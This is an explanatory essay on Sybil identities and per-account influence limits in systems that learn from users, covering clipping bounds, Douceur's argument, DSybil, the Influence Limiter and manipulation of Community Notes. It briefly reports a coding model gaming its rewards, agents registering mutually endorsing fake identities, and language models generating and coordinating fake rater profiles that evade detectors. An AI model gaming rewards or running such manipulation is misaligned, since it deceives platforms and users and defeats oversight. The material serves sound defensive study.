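# Sybil Identities and Per-Account Limits on Learning from Users

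## What per-account limits assume about who is behind an account

A per-account limit caps how much one account can change a system that learns from its users. Recommenders, for example, adjust to ratings, spam filters adjust to the messages people report, and some coding and chat models now take training steps based on how users react to their answers. Operators set these limits because some users want to manipulate what the system learns. But the limit applies to each account separately, so a person or organisation that controls many accounts gets the combined allowance of all of them. The remaining protection depends on the number of accounts one attacker controls, k, which is usually an assumption.

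User feedback can now change a model quickly. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how the programming-tool company Cursor retrains its coding model on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions and turns users' responses, such as keeping a suggested edit or sending a dissatisfied follow-up message, into reward scores. It then adjusts the model's weights based on those scores. After regression tests, Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. The post discusses at length how the model learned to game its rewards, but does not discuss users gaming them. It also mentions no per-account cap, though Cursor may well have one.

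In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on anti-abuse systems at Google, counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to try to teach the filter to let such messages through. Bursztein recommended that no small group of users or network addresses should supply a large fraction of the training data. An operator can limit the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. Without such a rule, an account's influence grows with the number of reports it sends, which a script can make very large.

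### Poisoning, and two ways to cap an account

Poisoning means supplying false or slanted data or feedback to change what a system learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. Model poisoning is mostly a problem for federated learning, in which many participants, such as phones or hospitals, each compute a model update on their own data and a server combines the updates. An update is a long list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives a direction and a distance to move the model. A dishonest participant can send an update with enormous numbers in it.

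A rate limit caps frequency: each account may make at most m contributions in a given period, so an attack that needs N contributions in that period needs at least N/m accounts. Clipping caps size. If $g_i$ is the contribution from account i and $\|g_i\|$ is its length, the server replaces it with

$$\hat g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

where C is a fixed bound. A contribution shorter than C passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length exactly C. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a design for banks and hospitals, has this rule as its first line of defence, ahead of a filter that discards extreme values.

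### The bound for one account and for k

If the server takes a plain average of n clipped contributions, replacing one account's contribution with all zeros changes the average by $\hat g_i / n$, which has length at most C/n. For k accounts the change is a sum of k such terms, so its length is at most kC/n. An attacker reaches that maximum by sending the same vector of length C from every account. Honest participants rarely come close, because their updates point in different directions and partly cancel, so the attacker's k accounts out of n can supply a good deal more than a k/n share of the actual movement.

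Over R rounds of training the attacker's total contribution is at most RkC/n. With n = 10,000 accounts:

| Accounts held by the attacker (k) | Largest shift in one round | Largest total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 C | 0.01 C |
| 100 | 0.01 C | C |
| 1,000 | 0.1 C | 10 C |

A single account needs 10,000 rounds to push the model as far as one full-length update would. A thousand accounts need ten.

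The bound doubles to 2kC/n if the baseline is honest contributions from the same k accounts instead of no contributions, because an attacker can replace a vector of length C with its exact opposite. Since n includes the attacker's own accounts, someone who adds 1,000 accounts to 10,000 honest ones holds about 9% of the total, not 10%.

The same linear growth appears in systems that don't use gradients. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, in which every new identity gets a small starting weight. By its lemma on multiple identities, the gain from k identities is at most proportional to k times that weight. According to the accompanying discussion, if k is large enough, their combined influence can still exceed that of well-established contributors.

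Even when k is known, kC/n bounds only how far the parameters move, and a short move in a well-chosen direction can change a model's behaviour a lot. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested clipping against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misclassify any input containing them. The experiments used 20 clients and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The attacker scaled each malicious update to exactly the clipping threshold, and one malicious client defeated the defence at every threshold that still let the model learn. In the notation above, that attacker had k = 1 and could shift the average by at most C/20 per round. NIST likewise says that clipping mitigates model poisoning only "to some extent", usually with some loss of accuracy.

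The bound also covers only what the attacker sends. In later rounds, honest participants compute their updates from a model that the attacker has already shifted, so their contributions change too. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) gives some idea of how much an indirect route can matter, though it studies a different setting, in which a treatment's effect is estimated from records that many sites pool. With 5% of the records open to attack, caps per network, per site and per contributor cut the median shift in the estimate from 4.47 to 1.79 when the auxiliary models behind the estimate stayed fixed. The caps helped much less when the analysts refitted those models on the poisoned data, cutting the median downward shift only from 0.605 to 0.552.

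### Sybil identities and Douceur's argument

A Sybil identity is one of several accounts that look independent but are controlled by a single actor. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a short paper Douceur presented in 2002 at the first International Workshop on Peer-to-Peer Systems. Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the name, after Flora Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The paper concerned systems that stored files or ran computations across many strangers' machines. These systems relied on copies so that if one machine failed or its owner cheated, the other machines could make up for it, but this works only if the copies are really on different machines.

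Douceur claims that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a participant in a large network cannot reliably tell many strangers from one stranger with many names. In his model, participants see only each other's messages, so they can check a newcomer's identity either by setting a test or by relying on the word of others.

**Tests of resources.** Two identities can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that a single machine could not do alone. A system might require each identity to solve its own computational puzzle within a time limit, or to store a large block of data that cannot be compressed. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass ρ tests at once and present ρ identities. If a cheap phone can pass, a server with 500 times the phone's computing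 power can pose as 500 phones. A well-built test can hold the attacker to that number, but no test can lower it without excluding the weakest honest users.

**Tests at different times.** Even that ceiling holds only if the checker tests every identity at once. Otherwise an attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity, then reuse the same machine for the next, with no limit on the total. Storage is a partial exception, because a checker can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails to produce them. But the test is only meaningful if the data fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for useful work. An ordinary website can't test everyone at once, because new users sign up all day.

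Suppose the network accepts any newcomer for whom q existing members vouch. An attacker who gets q identities through the resource test can have them vouch for any number of invented ones. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with no more power than the weakest participant can exploit vouching. The attacker divides the honest members into groups of q and presents a different identity to each group in turn, reusing the same machine. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities accepted.

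Douceur points out that if each bad participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad participants. Many distributed algorithms tolerate up to a third of identities being bad. With g = 100, they tolerate at most one bad participant in 300.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of the same vouching failure among AI agents. One agent registers many identities that endorse one another and build up clean histories. Another agent, checking the reputation pool before a deal, finds what looks like a widely used counterparty with many independent endorsements.

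Resource tests have also turned out weaker in practice than in Douceur's model, where each identity at least has to pass its own test. One phone number can often verify several accounts, and one network address can host several servers. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* when this kind of sharing makes k identities cheaper than k separate purchases. In an earlier paper on reuse over time, *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), the same group proves that if a resource is divisible, transferable and reusable, and influence is additive, the cost of maintaining many identities grows more slowly than the number of identities multiplied by how long they are maintained.

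Despite Douceur's result, Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov proposed a defense called Sisyphus in *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*. Members must solve puzzles repeatedly for as long as they stay in the network, so an attacker cannot finish with one identity and reuse the machine for another. A hash function uses each member's address to pick its vouchers, which prevents an attacker from choosing friendly ones. The position paper leaves some difficult parts open, including how to route a challenge safely past malicious machines. One suggested solution is a small core of mostly trusted machines. The paper also assumes that the network fixes part of every member's address. Both the trusted core and the fixed addresses closely resemble the authority that Douceur said was necessary.

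### What a central authority changes

An authority that can vouch for a one-to-one match between participants and identities removes the problem, since nobody then has to use puzzles or endorsements to infer that identities belong to different participants. Douceur points out that many systems rely on such an authority implicitly. A network that identifies machines by their internet addresses, for instance, relies on whoever allocates the addresses. He warns that a change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons can then quietly break the system's security. His example is a proposed privacy extension to internet addressing that would have let machines vary their own addresses.

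Douceur's result does not strictly apply to most systems that learn from users, because they have a central operator, such as the company that runs a recommender, that can refuse any account. But the operator issues accounts without knowing who is behind them. A sign-up form that asks for an email address can confirm only that someone controls that address. The operator needs to know who is behind each account to use its authority effectively, and until it does, k depends mostly on how much money and effort it takes to get an extra account.

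### Invented accounts, stolen accounts and real crowds

An attacker can reach a given k without inventing accounts. Bursztein observed that widespread rate limiting had fed a market in fake accounts and given attackers a reason to hijack other people's computers for their network addresses. Real people can also coordinate, as in 2017, when a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on the CNN app to lower its ranking. If the operator clips and averages, k accounts shift the result by up to kC/n in all of these cases, although an identity check treats them very differently.

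Checking that accounts belong to real people works well against invented accounts. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a digital certificate which shows only that its holder is a real person who has not had one from the same issuer before. The paper favours several competing issuers, to protect privacy, so k, the number of accounts one person can hold, would be small but greater than 1. If a service accepts credentials from five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can hold fifteen accounts.

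A hijacked account has already passed the check, because its rightful owner passed it. Stopping the thief takes other measures, such as credentials that expire or that the owner must periodically prove they still hold. A hijacked account is also worse for the operator than an invented one, because it replaces an honest contribution with a hostile one, whereas an invented account adds a hostile contribution and increases n. The relevant bound for hijacking is therefore the doubled one, 2kC/n.

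An identity check also does nothing about a crowd of real people with one account each, and it is not obvious that it should. A thousand customers who independently dislike an app and a thousand who agreed to attack it can submit the same ratings. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) argues formally that no method that uses only the reports can always distinguish independent observations from reworkings of a single one, because identical reports can come from independent observers and very different reports can come from the same observation.

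Paid participants fall somewhere between a crowd and a set of Sybils. Under the definition in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), an attacker who must hire one real person for every identity has not succeeded in a Sybil attack, because there are still as many people as identities. That definition is sensible for voting, where the aim is one vote per person, but too generous for a bound on influence, because the hired accounts all push in the direction their employer wants. Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, had this problem. It required participants to prove periodically that they were unique humans, but *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that hidden pools of accounts soon formed anyway, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid participants for turning up to the checks. According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*,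 a summary of the same study, three entities came to control about 19% of all accounts. If those accounts had contributed to a clipped average, the three entities together could have moved it by up to 0.19 C in every round, even with a verified human behind each account.

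## Recommenders that make raters earn influence: the Influence Limiter and DSybil

A clipping bound gives the same allowance C to a new account and to one with ten years of accurate ratings. Some recommender designs instead start every account with little or no influence, and raise it only when the account's ratings help the people who receive the recommendations. An attacker can still open a thousand accounts, but each must first give helpful ratings before it can do much harm. The Influence Limiter and DSybil, both from the late 2000s, work this way and come with proofs of how much an attacker can achieve and how much honest users lose because of the protection.

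### How fake raters push an item

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of other users. A simple version, the nearest-neighbour method, finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and averages their ratings of an item. In a shilling attack, someone who wants to promote a product creates accounts that pass for such neighbours and has them all rate the product highly. A typical fake profile combines a top rating for the product with "filler" ratings of other items, which make it resemble real users' profiles.

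Few users rate any given item, which helps the attacker. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) puts the usual share at around 1% or 0.1% of honest users. At 1%, an attacker with 100,000 accounts can match all the honest votes on an item in a system with 10 million honest users. So k should be compared with the number of accounts that rated the target, which is usually far smaller than n. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions an early side market in paid votes on Digg, a site where readers voted for news stories.

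Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, tested an attack of this kind on Netflix ratings. They took 4,000 real users' ratings of 500 films as honest data, then added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, so that fakes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of all profiles. Every fake profile in a set gave the top rating to the same 250 films and imitated the usual spread of ratings on the rest. They then measured how far predictions for 1,000 other real users moved. For users with long rating histories, the nearest-neighbour predictions moved significantly more than those of two probabilistic methods.

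Language models can now write the fake profiles. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, had GPT-4o-mini invent people who would plausibly like the target item, then choose, rate and review other items in character. On Amazon book ratings from 3,441 users, they added fake accounts equal to 5% of the real ones, or about 172. The target then appeared in 18.9% of one recommender's top-ten lists, compared with 10.0% for an older attack that fills its profiles with random ratings. Another old attack, which pairs top ratings for popular items with the lowest ratings for random ones, did just as well in that test and better on pet supplies, but much worse against a second recommender. The language-model profiles were also the hardest to find for both detectors tested.

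*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) went further by coordinating the accounts. One language model directs a group of fake users, who take turns exploring, promoting the target, behaving normally or staying inactive. It monitors the recommendations shown to its own accounts and slows down when the platform seems to be discounting them. On MovieLens-100K, a standard set of film ratings, the attack put an unpopular film in the top ten of 4.0% of test users, compared with 0.18% with no attack and about 1.4% for the best earlier attack on the same budget. One detector's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it finds with the share of flagged accounts that are fake, was 0.35 on these accounts and around 0.9 on earlier attacks.

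These attacks also get stronger with more accounts. Gu and colleagues found this for their own method. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), which attacked recommenders built on language models, reports steady gains on three datasets as fake users rise from 0.5% to 2.0% of the total.

One response is better detection. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens for suspicious users with behavioural checks that take little compute, then uses a language model to judge whether a user's choices make sense given the items' titles and descriptions. It performed well against six known attacks and some that were not used in training. But a profile built around a coherent invented person seems likely to be hard to detect this way, since its choices do make sense. An influence limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend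 on identifying fake accounts.

### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami borrow their idea from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose according to how much they improve the market's forecast. Consider the recommendations for one target user. The system keeps a balance for every rater, and updates it as follows:

1. When a rater rates an item, the system records its prediction for the target user immediately before and after.
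2. If the target user later rates the same item, the system compares the two predictions with that rating. The rater gains credit if the second prediction was closer and loses credit if it was further away.
3. The next time this rater rates something, the system shrinks the effect so that the worst possible harm is no larger than the rater's net credit so far plus a small starting allowance, B/k.

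Here k is the number of fake identities the designer plans for and B is the total damage the designer will accept from all of them. (The paper writes n and c for these, but n already stands for the total number of accounts here.)

Suppose the system measures error as the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, and estimates a 50% chance that the target user will like a film. A rater's enthusiasm would normally raise this to 70%. If the user likes the film, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, an improvement of 0.16. If not, it rises to 0.49, a harm of 0.24. A newcomer's allowance of 0.001 cannot cover that harm, so the system lets the prediction move only from 50% to about 50.1%. If the user likes the film, the newcomer gains almost 0.001 and its balance roughly doubles. After nine correct ratings in a row on films like this one, its balance is large enough for the full move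 to 70%.

The safety guarantee follows from the third step. A rater can never risk more than its balance, so the balance never falls below zero, and the rater can do at most B/k more harm than good. An attacker with k identities can therefore do at most B more harm than good in total. Resnick and Sami call a system with this property robust to k identities and damage B. The guarantee needs some mild technical assumptions about the attack, but it holds for any number of honest raters. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

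This scheme evaluates raters against the target user's own ratings, which the attacker's accounts cannot supply, whereas Community Notes evaluates them against the consensus among raters, which an attacker can join.

The guarantee limits only net damage, so an attacker can build up credit by rating many items helpfully, then use it to promote one item for a client. The seller of a single product may find this worth the effort. Resnick and Sami accepted this deliberately, because a strict limit on the damage to each item would also restrict the influence of raters who have proved helpful.

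The bound also applies only to one target user, or to one group of users who all see the same recommendations. An attacker who reaches a million separate users could do damage of up to B to each. The system can score a rating only if the target user eventually rates the item. If fake accounts push a good film so far down the list that the user never watches it, they may never lose influence for the harm. Adjusting for this kind of selection is one of the problems the letter leaves open.

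### What the limit costs honest raters

The system cannot distinguish genuine newcomers from fake ones, so it also ignores most of what genuine newcomers contribute. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost across all of an honest rater's ratings is at most on the order of log(k/B). The loss is logarithmic because each correct call roughly doubles a small balance, as in the worked example above, so the number of correct calls needed to grow from B/k to full influence is on the order of log(k/B).

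They also proved that any algorithm with the same robustness must have a worst-case loss of at least this order. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If an attacker has 1,000 accounts that guess by tossing a coin, about one can be expected to be right ten times in a row. With a million accounts, about 1,000 will have that record, and about one will be right twenty times in a row. A system designed to withstand a million identities therefore can't give much weight to a record of ten correct ratings, even though an honest expert may have the same record.

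The table below gives the figures for B = 1. Its third column omits constant factors, so it shows only how the burden on honest raters grows.

| Identities planned for (k) | Allowance for each | log₂(k/B) | Damage limit if k identities attack | Damage limit if 10k attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 20 | 1 | 10 |

In the film example, planning for a thousand times as many identities only roughly doubles the number of correct calls an honest newcomer needs, from nine to nineteen. But if ten times as many attackers arrive as the designer planned for, the damage limit rises tenfold, because every identity still gets the allowance B/k. Underestimating k is therefore much worse than overestimating it by the same factor, so a designer who is unsure should choose a k well above the best guess.

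That advice has a limit, because log(k/B) grows with k. If k is unbounded and B stays fixed, the information lost from each honest rater is also unbounded. Resnick and Sami point out that a recommender robust to unlimited Sybils in this sense must discard everything that genuine raters contribute. Ignoring all ratings is an easy way to get this robustness, but it makes the recommender useless.

Even a small logarithmic requirement can be hard to meet when users rate few things. The book data that Gu and colleagues used has about 12 interactions per user across 3,569 books. If people chose books at random, two users would have only a 4% chance of sharing even one. Popular books make overlap more common, but most raters would still never make nine correct calls for the same target user, let alone nineteen. Pooling many users into one target would help if their tastes are close enough for them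 to share recommendations. The letter leaves open the separate problem of how to safely combine evidence from several targets.

Another weakness of the Influence Limiter is that it holds a rater responsible only for the immediate change in the prediction, and ignores how the rating affects predictions after more ratings arrive. A fake rating might barely change the current prediction but make the recommender respond wrongly to the next honest rating, in which case the honest rater is held responsible for the error. The same trick is possible in a prediction market, but it is hard because a trader has to guess how other traders will react. A recommender usually runs a well-known algorithm, so an attacker can work out its response in advance. The bound B does not cover this indirect damage, much as the clipping bound does not cover the effect of a shifted model on later honest updates.

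### DSybil: trust from a fixed pot

DSybil deals with things that are simply good or bad for a given user, such as news stories on Digg or music files that may be corrupted. It uses only positive votes. Like the Influence Limiter, it keeps separate records for each user, whom Yu and colleagues call Alice. Every other identity starts with zero trust from Alice. When the trust of an object's voters adds up to at least 1, the object counts as "overwhelming". With the settings that the paper uses for its main bound, each round works like this:

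- If there are overwhelming objects, DSybil recommends any one of them. Otherwise it recommends an object at random.
- Alice reads the story or opens the file and reports whether it was good.
- If the object was good and not overwhelming, the voters who had zero trust share 0.5 equally between them. DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If the object was bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
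- If the object was good and already overwhelming, nobody's trust changes.

Without the last rule, fake accounts could gain trust without helping Alice, by voting for stories that were certain to be recommended anyway. Yu and colleagues show that an attacker could then cause a number of bad recommendations proportional to the number of fake accounts. The same is true if each good vote adds a fixed amount of trust instead of doubling the voter's trust. The rule has a drawback, because fake accounts that already have some trust can add their votes to a good story and make it overwhelming, which prevents the honest voters from gaining trust. But Alice still gets a good story when they do this.

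DSybil protects itself against large numbers of new accounts by making them share a fixed amount of starting trust. A billion new accounts voting for the same good story share the same 0.5 that ten would. If each new account got even a tiny amount of its own, an attacker could replace its identities after every bad vote indefinitely. A probation period wouldn't solve this, because an account could pass it by voting for ten good objects and then cheat.

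Fake accounts still dilute the share of trust that goes to honest voters. An average story in the Digg data has 1,239 honest votes. If all of those voters are new to Alice, each ends the round with about 0.0008 of trust, and a consistently helpful voter needs 11 more doublings to reach 1. With 10 billion fake voters on the same story, the helpful voter ends the round with about 0.0000000001 of trust and needs 34 doublings. Multiplying the number of voters by 8 million therefore makes honest voters take about three times as long to become influential.

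### DSybil's assumption about honest voters and its loss bound

DSybil can recommend well only if Alice's taste is common enough. The paper calls honest users "guides" if they share her taste and so seldom or never vote for things she would dislike. It defines the dimension D as the smallest number of guides whose votes together cover a given fraction f of the good objects. DSybil doesn't need the guides' identities or the value of D, but its guarantee is useful only if D is small.

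Yu and colleagues checked this on a year of Digg votes, from August 2007 to July 2008, with 496,622 users, 36,103 stories and about 45 million votes. They picked 1% of users at random to act as guides and found that fewer than five of them covered 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240. So few guides were enough because a small number of people vote on an enormous number of stories. Removing the 100 heaviest voters hardly changed the result, and activity was similarly uneven on four other rating sites. The Digg data does not show which users share tastes, so Yu and colleagues used randomly chosen guides in place of real groups of like-minded readers.

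Let M be the largest number of fake identities that vote for any one object, and W the largest number of honest ones. If at least half of the objects on offer each round are good, the expected number of bad objects that Alice consumes is at most

$$\frac{4}{f}\, D\, \lceil \log_2 4(W+M) \rceil$$

The logarithm is the number of times a guide's trust can grow before it reaches its maximum. Each of the D guides can go through this growth only once, unless it loses trust along the way. A random recommendation has a fair chance of being a good story that one of these guides voted for, so the period of random recommendations can't last long. The attacker can also use accumulated trust to get bad objects recommended, but each success destroys at least 0.5 of that trust. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on the order of this loss, D log M, in the worst case.

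For the evaluation, the researchers assumed that Alice reads 20 stories a day from a selection of 100 good and 100 bad ones, and that only 1% of users share her taste. The table shows what share of the stories she reads are bad if each story can have up to 10 billion fake votes.

| When the attack starts | Bad stories, at most |
|---|---|
| On Alice's first day | about 12% |
| After one day of use | about 6% |
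| After a month of use | about 4% |

Picking stories at random would give her 50%, and DSybil with no attack gives 1.3%. With only 1,000 fake voters per object, the first-day figure is still a little under 6%. This fits the formula, in which the logarithm rises only from 17 to 36 as M grows from 1,000 to 10 billion. Yu and colleagues calculated these percentages from the theorem, since nobody knows the best possible attack on DSybil. The attacks they simulated did less damage.

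People who have used DSybil for a while do better because their guides received a larger share of starting trust before the fake accounts arrived. The loss also depends more on how long honest people stay than on how many there are. If every guide votes on ten times as many stories, D and the loss both fall roughly tenfold. If the site instead has ten times as many users with the same habits, the loss falls only by a term proportional to D log 10.

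### Unlimited identities over time, but not all at once

Yu and colleagues say that DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of Sybil identities over time. This is compatible with Resnick and Sami's result because DSybil, while allowing any number of fake identities to exist over time, assumes that at most M of them vote for any one object. Its loss grows with log M. If M were unlimited, the bound on the loss would be infinite, and the paper's lower bound shows that no other algorithm could avoid this.

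In DSybil, replacing old identities with new ones doesn't help the attacker, because a new identity starts with zero trust and gains it only by voting for a good object. In the Influence Limiter, every new identity adds another B/k of possible damage, so the total number of identities matters as well as the number active at once.

The two systems also measure different losses. The Influence Limiter's B covers only damage from attackers, and the information lost from honest raters is a separate loss. DSybil's loss includes every bad recommendation, whether fake votes caused it or the system hadn't yet learned whom to trust. If M is ten times larger than expected, DSybil's bound adds only about three or four doublings for each guide.

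DSybil still needs some limit on M. It imposes none until the votes on an object pass a high threshold, such as a billion, and then requires each identity to solve a computational puzzle every week. As Douceur objected, an attacker may have far more computing power than an ordinary user, but even a very loose limit is good enough here because M matters only through its logarithm. If each puzzle takes a minute and voting on a story stays open for a week, 10 billion fake votes would need about a million hijacked computers that each run half the time. Defences based on links of trust between users, such as SumUp, could hold M lower, but for the same reason this would help little.

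A hijacked or bribed guide counts as one more fake voter in the bound, which hardly matters when M is in the billions. The exception is a guide who voted for many stories that nobody else with Alice's taste had voted for. Without that guide, D can rise, and Alice's loss is proportional to D. An attacker who could identify such guides might therefore do better to take over a few of their accounts than to create millions of new ones. However, the test without the 100 heaviest voters suggests that Digg had plenty of replacements.

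### Bounds that depend on the manipulated share

Yan and Van Roy prove a different kind of guarantee, one that doesn't require a record of each rater. It applies to what they call linear algorithms. When a linear algorithm learns from honest and fake profiles together, it produces a weighted mixture of the model it would have learned from the honest profiles alone and the model it would have learned from the fakes alone. The weights are the two groups' shares of the data, so if fakes make up a share r, the model learned from honest profiles gets weight 1 − r.

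As a user rates more products, it becomes clearer which of the two models fits that user, and the algorithm's predictions rely more on the better one. The mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest model gives it. The total distortion over a user's first t ratings therefore can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)), and the average per rating is

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{t} \ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

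Distortion here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The paper uses n where this formula has t. The bound holds even if the manipulators work together and know all the honest data.

Suppose a system correctly predicts whether users will like something 80% of the time, and 10% of its data is fake. By this bound, its accuracy can stay at 75% or better if it waits until a user has rated 21 products before making recommendations. If half the data is fake, the formula gives about 139 products.

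Since r = k/n when each account supplies one profile, this bound also depends on the number of honest users. With 10,000 honest profiles, a user has to rate about 19 products to get the same protection against 1,000 fake profiles, and about 923 against a million. Once fakes greatly outnumber honest users, the required history grows roughly with the logarithm of k, so there is again no protection against an unlimited number of them. More honest users reduce the required history, whereas the Influence Limiter's damage bound does not depend on the number of honest raters.

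Nearest-neighbour methods have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy construct an example in which every honest profile has a fake twin that agrees with it on everything the honest person rated and gives wrong ratings to everything else. However many products a user rates, the fake twins remain as similar to that user as the honest profiles are, so the typical error stays at about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their Netflix test, the two probabilistic methods stayed within the theoretical bound, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it.

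The bound has a serious gap as a defence against shilling because it averages over all the products a user rates. An attacker who promotes one product among hundreds can greatly change the predictions for that product while barely affecting the average, and the paper says that the bound gives no guarantee for any individual product. The fake profiles in the Netflix test promoted half of all the films, unlike those of an attacker trying to sell a single film.

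All three approaches depend on individual users having long histories. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, avoids this by pooling what honest users learn. His protocol needs only a constant number of interactions per honest user and no repeated interactions, and it works even when a large majority of users is malicious. In his model, users decide whether to accept each interaction they are offered and then receive a payoff between −1 and 1. He proves that malicious users, or users with different tastes, do very little damage to the rest. He also writes that operators at the time protected real reputation systems mostly by keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high-stakes uses, or using other information to spot malicious users.

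## Community Notes: when fake raters shift the consensus that judges them

X (formerly Twitter) publishes both the scoring code and the ratings for Community Notes, its fact-checking programme, so the programme doesn't rely on secrecy. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". An algorithm selects which notes everyone on X sees. Each account can rate a note only once, so N ratings on one note require N accounts. The algorithm also checks for agreement between people who usually disagree, and drops raters whose ratings often differ from the outcome. These last two protections depend on what the algorithm has learned from the raters.

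### How the algorithm scores a note

Under a simple majority vote, the side with more raters would choose the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who described the algorithm in *Birdwatch* (the programme's original name), instead wanted notes that appeal to people with different viewpoints. They count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and model the rating that rater u gives note n as

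$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, or bias, which in practice mostly tracks political leaning. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The algorithm fits all these values to the ratings together, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on bias, so the model attributes ratings to shared viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to the note's helpfulness.

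Suppose μ and every rater's leniency are 0.17, which is about average on X, and a note has an average number of ratings. If the raters' positions stay fixed, the formula gives these scores:

| Who rates the note | How they rate it | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −0.5, half at +0.5 | All "helpful" | 0.57 |
| Everyone at +0.5 | All "helpful" | 0.28 |
| Half at −0.5, half at +0.5 | "Not helpful" from the −0.5 side, "helpful" from the +0.5 side | 0.14 |

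X shows a note publicly if it scores at least 0.40 and its bias is below 0.5 in either direction, so only the note in the top row qualifies. Notes scoring −0.08 or lower are labeled "not helpful", and those in between are labeled "needs more ratings". In data from January 2025, 88% of notes needed more ratings and 8% counted as helpful.

The algorithm runs this calculation twice. After the first run, it gives every note a provisional label and checks how often each rater matched those labels. It then drops anyone who matched less than 66% of the time and recalculates the scores without them. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, only ratings made within 48 hours of a note's creation, and generally before it first received a "helpful" or "not helpful" status, count towards a rater's record. This stops people from building a good record by copying results they can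 already see, but it doesn't stop them from influencing the results they are judged against. The Influence Limiter avoids this problem by comparing raters with the target user's own later ratings.

### What happens as the share of bad raters grows

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the open-source algorithm on simulated data, because nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known characteristics. The raters gave 1,839,726 ratings, and the number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern on X. They then compared the notes that the algorithm published with those that deserved publication under its own thresholds.

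They made some of the raters bad. An indiscriminate bad rater rates honestly until a note is good enough to publish, then swaps "helpful" and "not helpful". A coordinated bad rater does this only to notes that lean a particular way, as a partisan might to protect politicians from correction.

| Bad raters | Share of raters | Accounts in the simulation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | about 12% | 1,290 | No helpful notes published |
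| Coordinated | about 20% | 2,150 | No helpful notes published from the targeted side |
| Coordinated, with the most vulnerable mix of honest raters tested | about 5% | about 540 | 90% of helpful notes from the targeted side unpublished |

In the coordinated attack with 20% bad raters, the share of targeted notes that got published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes from the other side were almost unaffected. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the opposing one.

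At the breaking point, every note the algorithm still published was unhelpful by the study's definition, mainly because the helpful ones had disappeared. An unhelpful note's chance of being published hardly changed, so the attack censored helpful notes rather than flooding X with unhelpful ones.

The study models bad raters regardless of who controls them, so the simulated ratings would be the same whether the 1,290 accounts belonged to one person or to 1,290 people who each dislike being corrected. Sybils are one way to reach the necessary share. The simulation converted existing raters into bad ones, which is closer to hijacking accounts than creating them. Someone who added new accounts to 10,750 honest ones would need about 1,466 to make up 12% of the total.

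The share of bad raters seems to matter more than their number. When Truong and colleagues increased the simulation from 20,000 notes to as many as 100,000, with 25% coordinated bad raters, the error rates barely changed. X's data from June 2025 contain 1,153,498 raters, 12% of whom would be about 138,000 accounts. An attack on the whole system would probably need fewer, because many of those people rated only a few notes and the simulation drew only on raters who had rated at least ten.

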